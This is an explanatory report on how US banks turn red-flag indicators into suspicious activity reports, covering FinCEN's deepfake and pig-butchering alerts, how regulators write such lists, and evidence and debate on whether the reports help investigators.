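# Red-Flag Indicators for Reporting AI-Enabled Misuse

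## What is a red flag, and how does a suspicion become a report?

In financial regulation, a red flag is an observable fact that makes a particular kind of wrongdoing more likely but does not prove it. Regulators publish lists of red flags so that bank staff can recognise crimes they have never seen. When a bank finds red flags in a customer's account and knows of no innocent explanation, the law in most countries requires it to tell the government in confidence. In the United States, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. Investigators can then search the reports.

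The American system grew out of the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which lets the Treasury require banks to keep records and to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. James Freis, a former director of FinCEN, traced reports based on suspicion alone to the Annunzio-Wylie Anti-Money Laundering Act of 1992, which replaced the older criminal referral forms. The SAR in its present form, a single report that every bank sends to one place, dates from 1996, and banks have had to file it electronically since 2013. Congress extended the system in 2001 and again in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020. When FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for banks' internal programmes, it recounted that the legislators behind the 2020 act thought the old framework was designed for decades-old technology and wanted agencies and banks to give each other more feedback.

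Other countries have much the same arrangement because the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets a common standard. Its Recommendation 20, as summarized in *AML Alert Investigation Workflow* by the compliance-software company Sanction Scanner, requires any financial institution to report promptly to its country's financial intelligence unit when it suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, that money comes from crime or relates to terrorist financing. These national units, such as FinCEN in the United States, receive the reports and pass intelligence to investigators. They exchange information through the Egmont Group, a network that had 182 members according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*.

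### One account, and the words for it

Suppose a student opens a bank account online. In its first nine days, fourteen people who have never paid the student before each send a few hundred dollars, $9,100 in all, and the student moves each payment to another account within the hour.

This may be a money mule account. FinCEN uses the term for people, and their accounts, that receive illegally acquired money and move it on for somebody else, knowingly or not. A typology describes how such a scheme works. In this one, a gang recruits a person with no known links to crime, has its victims pay that person, and moves the money out before the victims complain. The red flags follow from the typology. The account is new because the gang keeps replacing its accounts, the payers are unrelated because they are victims, and the balance drops to zero because the gang moves the money out quickly. None of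 these facts is a crime, and a student who collects everyone's share of a ski trip and pays the travel company as the money arrives would produce all of them.

FinCEN announces typologies and their red flags in advisories, alerts and notices. Advisories, which date back to 1996, describe a threat broadly. Alerts and notices, which both began in 2020, are shorter and deal with a particular scheme. Here "alert" means any of the three, since they do the same job for a bank. An alert usually ends with reporting instructions, including a key term that the bank should put in any SAR the alert prompted. If forty banks use the same key term in their reports on mule accounts, an analyst can search for that term to find all forty, instead of guessing how each bank worded its suspicion.

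### From the monitoring system to the database

Software would probably bring the student's account to the bank's attention. Tellers also notice suspicious activity, and a police inquiry or a new FinCEN alert can send staff back to accounts they had passed over. But large banks rely on automated monitoring, which FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, divides into two types. Rule-based systems pick out transactions that meet conditions the bank has set, such as several cash deposits of about $3,000 that total $30,000 within fifteen days. Adaptive systems compare an account with its own past activity or with a group of similar customers. The student's account is nine days old and has almost no history, so only a rule about new accounts or a comparison with other students would catch it. Banks also call the result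 of this monitoring an alert, but this report uses "hit" to avoid confusion with FinCEN alerts.

An analyst then looks at the hit. She has the student's application, the stated purpose of the account, the transactions and whatever a web search turns up, and she can have someone ask the student what the payments were for. If the answer is a ski trip and the money went to a travel company, she closes the case. Otherwise she sends her written findings to the officer or committee that decides whether to file. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, which is the job of the police. The examiners' manual describes the decision to file as "an inherently subjective judgment" and instructs examiners to check that the bank has a sound process instead of second-guessing each outcome.

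The legal test comes from a Treasury regulation, published online in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*. A bank must report a transaction, or several taken together, of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" any one of the following:

- The money comes from illegal activity, or the transaction is meant to disguise where such money came from.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, for example by splitting a large cash deposit into small ones.
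- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not what this customer would normally do, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The words "reason to suspect" matter because a bank still has a duty to report if it fails to draw the conclusion its own records point to. The student's account fits the last item on the list even if nobody at the bank can name the underlying fraud. A cash deposit just under $10,000 is not enough by itself, though many banks had come to treat such deposits as reportable. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the banking regulators, says the bank also needs some reason to think the customer was avoiding the limit on purpose. It adds that banks need not write down why they decided against filing, a practice that had created a good deal of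 paperwork and that the older text of the examiners' manual still advises.

A bank may file a report on amounts below $5,000 but does not have to. There is no minimum when the bank's own insiders commit the crime, and the threshold rises to $25,000 for some crimes in which the bank cannot identify a suspect. ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, state associations support bills to raise BSA reporting thresholds* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would raise the $5,000 threshold to $10,000. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that his department was considering higher thresholds and some allowance for how long a bank has known its customer. With a $10,000 threshold, the bank would no longer have to report the student's $9,100. An allowance for long-standing customers would not remove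 that requirement, because the account is nine days old, so it seems the better-targeted of the two ideas if the concern is mule accounts.

The bank has 30 calendar days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. That period starts when someone at the bank has reviewed the activity and has reason to think it suspicious, not when the software flags it. If the system flagged the student's account on day 9 and the analyst reached her conclusion on day 26, a report on day 56 would be on time, almost seven weeks after the last victim paid. If the activity is ongoing, as in an active laundering scheme, the bank must also call the police at once. A SAR is still a poor way to stop a payment. FinCEN runs a separate Rapid Response Program to help victims of some online frauds freeze and recover money that has gone abroad.

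Most of the form consists of boxes for names, account numbers, dates, amounts and types of activity. The narrative, a free-text account of what happened and why it looked wrong, makes the report useful. The examiners' manual treats it as critical because it is the only place where the bank explains its suspicion, and a disorganised narrative can make the report close to useless. The key term also goes in the narrative. The bank may attach a spreadsheet of transactions, but it may not just write "see attachment" in place of the narrative. It must keep its supporting records for five years and hand them to the police or regulators on request, without a court order.

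The report then goes into FinCEN's database. In fiscal 2025, 464 federal, state and local agencies could query it with a tool called BSA Search, which accepts lists of names, identification numbers and addresses. Say a detective has a complaint from a woman who paid a $650 deposit into the student's account for a flat that did not exist. He searches for the student's name and finds the SAR, and he may also find reports from two other banks on accounts with the same home address. Those reports would give him a lead on a network, and he can ask the banks for the records behind them.

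### What the student may not be told

The student is not told about any of this. Nobody at the bank may reveal a SAR, or anything that would show that one exists, to the person it concerns. If a court in a private lawsuit demands one, the bank must refuse and inform FinCEN. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026) gives the regulators' reasons: disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file.

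They issued the statement because banks had grown so cautious that they were unsure what they could say to customers. The ban covers the report but not the underlying facts. The bank may ask the student where the money came from, explain how mule schemes recruit people, and give suspected fraud as its reason for closing the account. FinCEN accepts that a well-informed customer could work out from this that a report was filed. But the student still cannot see the report or correct it, and federal law protects the bank from a lawsuit over filing it. A student who really was collecting for a ski trip might stay in the database as a suspect without ever finding out.

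### Fingerprints, patterns and words

The red flags on the student's account all concern behaviour. Applying the method to other industries means dealing with two more kinds of indicator, which go wrong in different ways.

The simplest red flag is an exact match. A file fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters computed from a file. Identical copies give identical strings, so a platform can recognise a known illegal image without anyone having to look at it again. Platforms can also check for internet addresses that criminals have used. Computers can compare millions of items with a list, and a match shows that the file or address is the same. What it implies about a person is less certain, since everyone in a student residence may share one internet address. Exact matching also fails when criminals change the file or address. Altering a single pixel changes an ordinary fingerprint,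 though engineers have built more tolerant ones for images, and criminals can get a new address for almost nothing.

Patterns of behaviour are harder for criminals to change, because the crime often requires them. A gang can change its mule's name every week, but it still has to move the money out of the account. The difficulty is that somebody has to set the thresholds, such as how new the account must be, how many people must pay into it and how fast the money must leave. The examiners' manual gives the example of a filter that catches only cash transactions above $10,000 a day, which will miss customers who deliberately stay just below that amount. Comparing an account with its own history can also miss suspicious activity. A cheque-cashing business should be withdrawing cash to pay its customers, but if it has always deposited large amounts instead, new deposits will look normal.

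Other red flags are judgements about what someone said. Suppose the student tells the bank, "My boss asked me to forward it and keep fifty dollars." To a trained listener, that is close to an admission of being used, and no calculation on the account data would have revealed it. But the same words can come from people with different purposes. A fraudster, a novelist and a trainee in a bank's compliance department might all ask a chatbot the same question about how banks detect mule accounts. Banks get only a little of their evidence from what people say, while a company that runs a chatbot gets most of its evidence that way.

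### Who sees what when someone misuses AI

If the gang that advertised the nonexistent flat had used a chatbot to write the advertisements and answer would-be tenants in several languages, four parties would each know part of what happened.

| Party | What it sees | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Prompts and replies; the user's account, payment details and internet address | Whether anyone published the text, and whether anyone paid |
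| Online platform | The advertisement, the messages to tenants, the accounts that sent them | Who or what wrote the text; where the money went |
| Bank | Fourteen deposits, the transfers out, the student's identity documents | The advertisement and the conversation that led to each payment |
| Police | Victims, their losses, their copies of the messages | The other victims, who may have complained elsewhere or not at all |

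Each piece of evidence can look innocent on its own. A letting agent with many properties would ask the chatbot for similar advertisements. A platform carries thousands of real listings that have stilted wording and come from new accounts. The bank may be seeing payments for a ski trip. The police have a real victim, but often only after the money has gone. Together, the evidence leaves very little doubt, because the advertisement names a flat, the messages give an account number, and money enters and leaves that account on the days the messages were sent.

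This argument for sharing also applies to other misuse, such as a hacker who has a model write malicious code and then uses it against a company the developer has never heard of. Sharing helps less if the gang runs a freely downloadable model on its own computers, because no developer sees the prompts and the first row of the table is empty. Sharing also spreads mistakes. A letting agent whom the developer wrongly suspects could lose a chatbot account, a platform account and a bank account in the same week, with no single company able to explain why.

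Banks at least have a form, an address to send it to and a legal test for when to send it. FinCEN, a regulator that can read reports from the whole industry, also sends them descriptions of new schemes. In November 2024, for example, it warned them about deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio and video made with AI.

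## How did a regulator write red flags for deepfake fraud?

From 2023 onwards, banks filed more and more suspicious activity reports (SARs) describing customers who seemed to have used AI to fake a document, a face or a voice. FinCEN's analysts compared those reports with press coverage and with information from the police and other agencies. On 13 November 2024, FinCEN (2024) published the resulting deepfake alert, FIN-2024-Alert004. The six-page alert contains a typology, nine red flags and a key term.

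The typology covers two different crimes. In one, a criminal tries to open a bank account in a false name. He alters a real photograph or generates a new one for a driving licence or passport, and may combine it with stolen or invented personal details to create a synthetic identity. Banks told FinCEN that some of these applications had succeeded. The criminals then used the accounts to receive and launder money from cheque fraud, card fraud, loan fraud and false unemployment claims.

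In the other, the criminal deceives a bank's customer or employee. He might clone a grandson's voice and phone the grandmother about an emergency, or pose as a company executive and order a transfer. One case FinCEN cited involved a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake "chief financial officer".

FinCEN also described how banks had caught the fake identities, often after the account was open. Staff re-examined the application documents, ran the photograph through a reverse image search and found the same face in an online gallery of AI-generated ones. In other cases, unusual account activity, such as heavy payments to gambling sites or a login from an unlikely place, prompted a review that exposed the fake identity document.

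This limited what FinCEN could learn. If a deepfake passed the first check and the account then showed no suspicious activity, the bank filed no report, and the case could not inform the red flags. The list therefore describes the deepfakes that banks noticed in 2023 and 2024, which were presumably less convincing than the ones they missed.

### The nine red flags

FinCEN published the nine as a single list. The table sorts them by what the bank has to look at.

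| What the bank looks at | Red flags | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The image or text | The photo shows signs of alteration, or the person in it looks much older or younger than the stated date of birth. The photo matches one in an online gallery of AI-generated faces. Deepfake-detection software flags the photo or video. Software that detects AI writing flags the customer's profile or answers. | Mostly |
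| Agreement between records | The customer's identity documents contradict each other. The customer's location or device does not fit the documents. | No |
| Behaviour during identity checks | The customer uses a third-party webcam plugin in a live check, or asks to change the means of communication because of suspicious glitches. The customer declines multifactor authentication, such as a code sent to a phone on top of a password. | Partly |
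| Account activity | A new or little-used account makes rapid transactions, pays large sums to risky payees such as gambling sites and digital asset exchanges, or has many chargebacks or rejected payments. | No |

The signs in the image or text make this a list about AI, but they are also the most likely to go out of date. FinCEN acknowledged in the alert that generative AI could in many cases already produce material that people struggle to tell from the real thing. Visible flaws were therefore becoming less useful as a sign in 2024, and image models have improved a great deal since. A gallery match is strong evidence, because an honest applicant has no reason to send a bank a face from such a site. But it won't catch criminals who generate a new face, which takes seconds.

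The flag based on detection software may stay useful longer, because the software can improve along with the fakes if the bank keeps buying new versions. FinCEN gave no error rates for any product, so a bank cannot know how many genuine licence photos the software would reject. Checking whether the photo fits the date of birth should also remain fairly useful, since it compares the photo with another record. Honest people sometimes fail this check, usually because the photo is ten years old.

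The flag for AI-written text has lost the most value. It is specific to AI, but plenty of honest customers use AI too. Someone who is unsure of their English may well ask a chatbot to write the sentence that explains where their income comes from, and software that works properly will flag them. A machine-written answer was perhaps a little odd in 2024, but a bank can learn almost nothing from one today.

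Contradictions between records are not specific to AI, since forgers produced mismatched papers long before it. FinCEN had published a separate notice about counterfeit US passport cards seven months before its deepfake red flags. These contradictions also remain fairly useful as red flags even when image generation improves, because a criminal has to make a licence, a utility bill, a phone's location and an internet address agree, and only the first two are pictures.

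These red flags have many innocent explanations. People change their names when they marry, move without updating their licence, travel, and use services that hide their location. A foreign student who opens an account from home before term starts would have a passport and phone in one country and an address in another, and the bank's checks would treat that mismatch as suspicious.

The list includes webcam plugins because they let someone feed a prepared video into a check that is supposed to be live. It includes glitches because a synthetic face may fail when the examiner asks for something unexpected, and blaming a bad connection is the easiest way to get out of the call. FinCEN acknowledged that criminals might already be able to generate audio and video in answer to live prompts, though their responses could contain inconsistencies. As those responses improve, criminals will have less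 reason to avoid the call, so the excuses should become rarer. The plugin should remain a useful sign for longer, since the fake video still has to enter the call somehow.

Many honest customers also use webcam software to blur their background, and many have poor internet connections. Some decline multifactor authentication because they do not own a smartphone or do not want to share a phone number. These people are probably older and poorer than the average customer, so a bank that relied heavily on this group of flags would probably burden them most.

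The account-activity flag will probably stay useful the longest, because a gang with a more convincing fake licence still has to move the money. But the flag is so general that the student with the ski-trip money would have triggered it by day nine without using any AI. Two stronger signs appear earlier in the alert but are missing from the final list of nine: accounts that withdraw money immediately after each deposit, by routes that are hard to reverse, and groups of similar accounts that seem to act together. It is a pity that the second was left out, because cheap fake identities make it practical to open dozens of accounts.

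FinCEN warned banks that "no single red flag is necessarily indicative of illicit or suspicious activity" and told them to weigh the surrounding facts. Counting flags is not enough, because several can have the same cause. An honest customer applying from abroad on a weak connection may be flagged for a foreign device location, a video call that keeps dropping and being unable to receive a text message. Three flags from unrelated sources are much stronger evidence. A bank would have good grounds for suspicion if the customer's face looked thirty but the date of birth made them sixty-one, the two identity documents gave different addresses, and the new account sent everything it received to an offshore exchange.

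Nearly all nine flags concern a false customer, and almost none would help with the cloned grandson or the $25 million video call. In those cases, a real customer makes the payment from a long-established account. The sender's bank has to rely on the red flags for older kinds of fraud, such as email impersonation and the exploitation of elderly people. The ninth flag might still help the receiving bank if the criminal has the money sent to a new account.

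### What the key term can find

A bank that suspects a deepfake should write FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD in field 2 of the SAR, which is a short note to FinCEN, and in the narrative. The narrative should also include the key terms for whatever fraud the deepfake served, which can be a long list. FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026), a reminder about relationship scams, refers banks to five alerts for their key terms, including the deepfake alert. If an elderly widow invests in cryptocurrency on the advice of an online suitor with a generated face, and pays at a cryptocurrency kiosk, her bank could reasonably use the key terms from four of the five.

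Some banks will forget to include the code, and FinCEN has usually provided a second way to find the reports. *Elder Financial Exploitation*, FinCEN's study of reports filed in the year to June 2023, covers every SAR that included the key term from a 2022 advisory or had the elder exploitation box ticked. There were 155,415 of them, reporting more than $27 billion in suspicious activity. The deepfake alert names no box to tick, so if a bank leaves out the code, analysts have to guess how it worded its suspicion.

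FinCEN's public list of key terms showed the deepfake term as still in force in July 2026. FinCEN does sometimes withdraw terms, including one on settler violence in the West Bank in 2025 and one on passports sold by St Kitts and Nevis in February 2026. It does not appear to have published a count of the reports that carry the deepfake term. As of June 2026, its index of *Financial Trend Analyses*, the studies it makes from such reports, had no heading for deepfakes. So nobody outside the government can tell how often banks have used the term.

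Even a published count would be hard to interpret. Banks add the term when something wrong with the face, voice or text makes them suspect AI. Once the fakes are good enough to go unnoticed, a bank may still report the account because of its transactions, but under a different code or none. The deepfake count could therefore fall even as deepfakes became more common.

### Three years of "pig butchering" reports

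FinCEN has published much more about another key term, "pig butchering", which is what perpetrators call a type of investment scam. FinCEN (2023) warned banks about these scams in September 2023. A scammer messages a stranger, often pretending to have the wrong number, and builds a friendship or romance over weeks. He then recommends a cryptocurrency investment on a website he secretly controls. The site shows large fake profits, and the scammer may let the victim withdraw a little money to encourage a bigger investment. When the victim tries to withdraw the rest, the scammer demands taxes or fees, and he disappears once the victim stops paying.

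The alert contained fifteen red flags and the key term FIN-2023-PIGBUTCHERING. In most of the flags the customer is the victim, so a mistake does much less harm than with a deepfake flag. If a bank wrongly suspects that a customer is being scammed, the customer only has to take an awkward phone call. The flags include a customer with no history in cryptocurrency who suddenly sends a large sum to an exchange, one who borrows against a house to buy cryptocurrency, and one who labels transfers to an exchange as "taxes" or "fees".

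Banks responded quickly. Dara Daniels (2024), who led research and analysis at FinCEN, told a House subcommittee in September 2024 that the agency had received more than 8,600 filings citing the alert, 98 percent of them about newly identified activity. Monthly filings rose from 437 in December 2023 to over 1,560 in August 2024. More than 600 banks and similar institutions sent 45 percent of the filings, and just 27 money services businesses sent 44 percent, nearly all of it from cryptocurrency exchanges. FinCEN's analysts found from the reports that scammers were in contact with their victims for more than 100 days on average, and they identified dozens of variations on the scheme in the alert.

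FinCEN published its full analysis on 3 September 2026. It examined 33,904 reports, filed between the day of the 2023 alert and the end of 2025, on about $12.7 billion of activity. According to The Record's *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*, about 1,300 institutions filed them, and each typically saw only one phase of a scam. Together, the reports covered the phases that individual institutions missed. Victims raised the money in a recognisable order, according to PYMNTS's *FinCEN Says Stopping Crypto Scams Means Catching How Customers Fund Them* (2026). They emptied current and savings accounts, sold investments and retirement holdings, and then turned to home-equity loans, credit cards and personal loans. A bank that knows this order could step in before the borrowing starts. One victim described by The Record took almost $150,000 from his retirement account, borrowed against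 his home, and was turned down twice for personal loans.

FinCEN published a new alert with new red flags on the same day as the analysis. The 2023 alert was mostly about how scammers treat a victim, while the 2026 findings have far more about the business behind the scams. Scam centres, largely in Southeast Asia, buy services such as account creation and money laundering on online "guarantee marketplaces". Professional launderers set up accounts and shell companies for them, then move the proceeds through money mules and through transfers of stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency) to exchanges outside the United States. In November, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Hosts Public-Private Exchange Event to Combat Transnational Scam Centers* (2026), FinCEN brought banks, cryptocurrency firms and police together to share what they knew about the centres'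 finances.

The feedback loop works in the sense that an alert prompted reports that analysts could find, count and study, and their findings went into a better alert. The process took almost exactly three years, which may be fast enough for a scam whose basic method hardly changes but looks slow for deepfakes. Two years after the November 2024 list came out, no one has published a study of the reports it prompted.

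It is much harder to say whether the loop reduced fraud. A rising number of reports could mean more scams, more bank staff who recognise them, or more filers who remember the code, and we can't tell which from the reports alone. ABA Banking Journal gives the average growth in reports over the whole period as 10.9 percent a month, but the totals suggest that growth was uneven. If the 2024 and 2026 figures count the same kind of report, about 25,300 of the 33,904 arrived in the last sixteen months, or roughly 1,580 a month, which is hardly more than in August 2024. Most of the growth seems to have come in the first year, when banks were still learning to use the label.

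The $12.7 billion is what FinCEN called "financial activity tied to suspected" scams, not a measure of losses. The Record described it as money stolen from Americans. FinCEN noted in its elder-exploitation study that such totals may include attempted payments that were never completed. The total could also count the same money twice, if the victim's bank and the exchange that received the money both reported it.

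Other evidence suggests that fraud kept growing. FinCEN's 2023 alert, using FBI figures, put reported losses from cryptocurrency investment fraud at $2.57 billion for 2022, and Daniels put losses from all cryptocurrency fraud at more than $5.6 billion for 2023. The two figures may not cover quite the same crimes, and the second includes only a few months after the alert. The House Financial Services Committee's *Fighting Back* (2026), which covers all types of fraud, concluded that victims and losses were both still growing exponentially. This does not show that the alert failed, because losses might have been higher without it. To measure its effect, researchers would need to compare victims at banks that acted on the red flags with victims at banks that did not, and FinCEN's published figures do not allow that.

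The loop can also reinforce the assumptions behind the red flags. In 2023, FinCEN told banks to watch for customers who cash in savings early or borrow against their homes to buy cryptocurrency. Three years later, its analysts found many such customers in the reports. These behaviors may well be typical of victims, but banks were looking for them, and victims who paid in other ways were less likely to appear in a report. The finding on age is more informative because no red flag was based on age. According to The Record, adults over 60 made up only about a quarter of the reports, so a bank that warned only elderly customers would miss most of the victims.

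Some of the fifteen flags on the 2023 list have aged better than others. One was a customer's mention of an investment site with poor spelling or grammar and an amateurish design. Any scammer can now fix those faults with a chatbot in an afternoon, and a bank that took good English as reassurance would be worse off than one that had never read the flag. The borrowing flag is still useful because it depends on how much money the victim has, which a scammer's AI tools can't change.

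### Official lists since the deepfake alert

The deepfake alert is still the main official list of red flags for AI-enabled fraud in the United States. FinCEN published alerts on subjects from oil smuggling to the World Cup between that alert and July 2026, but none of the titles it added to its key-term list in that period mentions AI or deepfakes. In a March 2026 threat assessment, the international police organisation INTERPOL (2026) estimated that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods, and warned of "agentic" systems that can plan and carry out a complete fraud campaign on their own. The assessment does not tell bank staff what to look for in an account. An agent that fills in hundreds of applications without contradicting itself would also weaken the deepfake alert's flags about mismatched records, which are otherwise robust.

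FinCEN's alert of July 2026 on student aid may be a better guide to where red flags are heading, even though AI is not in its title. Fraudsters enrol at American colleges under false or stolen identities, collect federal aid and never attend. FinCEN (2026) cited press reports about colleges fighting off bots and "ghost students", so at least some of the applicants are likely to be software. The law firm Orrick (2026) picked out three of the alert's red flags:

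- An account with no history of enrolment receives an aid refund that belongs to an unrelated person.
- A new account receives aid refunds and nothing else.
- Someone opens several accounts online in a short time, and each receives one refund.

A bank can check all three without judging whether a face or an essay is real, so better AI will not make them obsolete. The last one also detects groups of accounts that act together, the sign that FinCEN left out of its nine red flags for deepfakes.

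## Do suspicious activity reports help investigators?

Suspicious activity reports (SARs) help a good deal with cases that investigators have already opened, but they start relatively few. FinCEN's review of fiscal 2025 contains evidence for both claims. Banks and other financial institutions filed 4.8 million SARs that year, about 13,000 a day, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Police and other agencies searched FinCEN's data 63.9 million times. Neither figure measures how many criminals would have got away without the reports.

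### Starting a case and helping with one

When the detective searched for the student's name, he already had a victim, a payment and a suspect. The SAR led him to other banks and other accounts, but he would have investigated without it. Now suppose no tenant had complained. An analyst reading new SARs notices that three banks have reported new accounts at the same address, and that money never stays in any of them for more than an hour. She opens a case that would not exist without the reports.

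In fiscal 2025, almost 89 percent of criminal investigations by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, had a main suspect who appeared in at least one Bank Secrecy Act filing, and nearly 80 percent had one who appeared in a SAR (IRS, 2026). But only 11.7 percent of the investigations began with a filing. According to FinCEN, 89.3 percent of those began with a SAR, so SARs started roughly one investigation in ten.

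The 80 percent figure counts suspects who appear in a SAR, whether or not an investigator used it. It also doesn't separate reports filed before the investigation began from those filed afterward, and a bank that receives a subpoena about a customer may well review the account again and file a report.

Still, the figure is much too high to be a coincidence. Financial institutions filed about 18.4 million SARs in the four years to September 2025. Even if each had named a different American adult, they would have covered only about 7 percent of adults. Older reports would raise that share, but not to anywhere near 80 percent. Banks seem to notice many of the people tax investigators end up pursuing.

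The equivalent figure for currency transaction reports (CTRs), which banks must file on cash transactions above $10,000, is 66.8 percent. That is less impressive, because banks also file CTRs on ordinary cash businesses such as busy restaurants. FinCEN also gives a 98 percent conviction rate for tax cases with a filing, but no rate for cases without one, so we can't tell whether the filings made a difference.

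In fiscal 2025, the FBI had 5,957 arrests, 4,727 indictments and 2,795 convictions of people "tied to" Bank Secrecy Act reports, according to FinCEN. The share of active investigations linked to a suspicious activity report or currency transaction report ranges from 15.1 percent in international terrorism to 47.6 percent in the drug task forces, with complex financial crime at 38.8 percent. FinCEN does not give the number of investigations that began because of a report.

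By a rough calculation from the FBI table, suspects in the five programmes it covers appeared in about 20,100 SARs that year, or one in every 240 filed, if no report counts twice. Most SARs evidently describe people in whom the FBI has no current interest. Those reports were not necessarily useless, since some will have concerned tax cases, state police cases or crimes that nobody has investigated yet.

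### The estimate of 275 investigations

Anthony (2026), in *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, turned the tax agency's percentages into a count. He was writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and he wants to abolish the Bank Secrecy Act. FinCEN's review does not say how many tax investigations there were in 2025, so he averaged earlier years and got 2,631. The rest is multiplication:

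2,631 × 0.117 × 0.893 ≈ 275

Anthony's arithmetic is right, but his description of it is wrong. He wrote that SARs began 11.7 percent of investigations, but that is the share for all types of filing. On his assumptions, about 308 cases began with a filing, about 275 of them with a SAR. He then compared the 275 with all 28.7 million filings, of which 21.5 million were currency transaction reports (CTRs). A like-for-like comparison gives one tax investigation for every 17,500 SARs, or one for every 93,000 filings of all types. Both yields are still very low.

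The bigger problem is that the estimate covers only one agency, while 464 have access to BSA Search. It also misses some of the tax agency's own work. The agency's investigators lead or take part in SAR review teams in all 94 federal judicial districts. These teams read the filings and pass leads to the appropriate federal agency. If a team refers a fraud ring to the FBI, the case is not among the 275.

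The comparison also assumes that each report should lead to its own investigation. The 37 cases that agencies nominated for FinCEN's fiscal 2025 awards for good use of its data involved 16,172 reports, an average of more than 430 each. These were showcase cases, so the average for all cases must be far lower, but one gang can easily be the subject of dozens of reports from many banks.

Anthony also makes an argument that does not depend on the number. If most reports become useful only after the police have a suspect, he says, the police could get a warrant for the bank records instead. They would first need to know which bank to ask, but FinCEN already runs a service that could tell them. In fiscal 2025, agencies used it to ask almost 13,900 institutions about 6,883 people suspected of terrorism or money laundering. They received 64,259 positive responses, more than nine per person.

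Under Anthony's proposal, a warrant would give investigators the transactions but not what made the bank suspicious of them, because a bank with no duty to report would have little reason to write that down. A warrant also could not help in cases that nobody had thought to open. How much investigators would lose therefore depends on how many cases SARs start across all agencies, a number FinCEN has not published.

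Using SARs for reference also depends on knowing a customer's verified name, which banks have and other companies often lack. An AI developer may know only an email address and a payment card, so a detective who searches for a name would not find the developer's report.

### Nobody keeps track of which reports were useful

FinCEN relies partly on user surveys in place of outcome data. About 1,400 BSA Search users completed a survey in fiscal 2025. Of those, 91 percent found the data valuable, 90 percent said it helped identify new leads, and 86 percent had used it to open a new investigation or examination.

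Contrary to Anthony's view, the last figure is consistent with the tax agency's 11.7 percent, because an investigator who opened one case in ten from a SAR can truthfully answer yes. The survey's weakness is that the people who replied may not represent all users. FinCEN warns that its response rates are below 80 percent and that it has not analysed how non-respondents might differ. It trained 15,300 users that year alone, so the 1,400 respondents are probably a small minority, and someone who finds the database useless has little reason to answer a survey about it.

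The search count is not a much better measure of value. Only 2.52 million of the 63.9 million searches went through BSA Search. The rest came from federal agencies that have the data in their own systems. The tax investigators made more than 3.9 million searches, or about 1,500 for every case they open in a typical year. That is too many to run by hand, so software presumably checks long lists of names in bulk.

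In 2022, Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that FinCEN learns little about how the police use reports, or whether the reports affect cases, because "agencies largely do not collect such data" (quoted in ABA Banking Journal, *Government watchdog*, 2022). FinCEN therefore can't give banks the full feedback that the 2020 act calls for. GAO recommended that the Justice Department include the use of these reports in its work to improve data collection. The department neither agreed nor disagreed.

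GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) did measure how often law enforcement used CTRs. Financial institutions filed roughly 167 million of them in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4 percent through FinCEN's portal during that time. Some agencies also download the data and read it on their own systems, which FinCEN does not monitor. GAO got 2023 figures from several of these agencies and found that, in that year, agencies accessed less than 3 percent of the ten-year total through either the portal or their own systems.

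This finding does not apply to SARs. A bank files a CTR because of the amount of cash, whether or not anyone there suspects a problem. The $10,000 threshold dates from 1972 and would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if the Treasury had raised it with inflation, so a rule meant for exceptional sums now covers a car dealer's routine cash deposits. A bank files a SAR only when an employee has looked at the activity and could not explain it, so investigators presumably open a much larger share of SARs.

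Even CTRs may be worth collecting despite their low use. GAO calculated that adjusting the reporting threshold for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90 percent in every year since 2014. But the tax agency says that nearly half of the investigations it opened in fiscal 2025 had a main suspect with a CTR below $20,000, and those reports would be among the first eliminated.

The lack of tracking hurts banks most directly. A bank that files 500 SARs a month on suspected mule accounts does not find out which 50 described a real gang, so it can't adjust its filters to find more like them. American law lets it share information with other banks, but they don't know either. In March 2025 the IRS began a programme, CI-FIRST, to give financial institutions feedback on their reports. It may help with financial crimes that the IRS investigates, but a bank that reports a romance scam will usually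 need feedback from someone else.

### Crying wolf

A bank that isn't told which of its reports were useful will pay more attention to the consequences of not reporting. Regulators can fine it for missing a suspicious activity report, while an unnecessary one only takes time to write. Banks call the result defensive filing, which means reporting to avoid a penalty rather than because the report is likely to help.

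In a 2007 paper, *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, the economist Előd Takáts, then at the International Monetary Fund, built a formal model of how banks report suspicious transactions. In the model, a bank monitors transactions, privately judges how suspicious each one is, and decides which to report. The government uses the reports to choose what to investigate, and it fines the bank if money laundering that the bank did not report later comes to light. The government can see whether the bank reported a transaction, but not how suspicious the bank was of it.

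A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect of a bigger fine. Suppose a report costs the bank $200 to prepare, the fine for a missed case is $100,000, and the authorities discover one missed case in twenty. Failing to report a real case costs the bank $5,000 on average, so the bank saves money on average by filing whenever the chance of laundering is above 4 percent ($200 divided by $5,000). If the government raises the fine to $1 million, that threshold falls to 0.4 percent. The bank then reports many people it thinks are almost certainly innocent, even though it has learned nothing new about its customers.

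Excessive reporting harms investigators because their time is limited. Suppose they can follow up 100 reports a month, chosen at random. If a bank files 200 reports, 40 of which identify real criminals, investigators will find about 20 of them. If a higher fine for failing to report leads the bank to file 2,000, of which 60 identify real criminals, investigators will find only about three. A bank that reported every transaction would give the government no more guidance than one that reported none.

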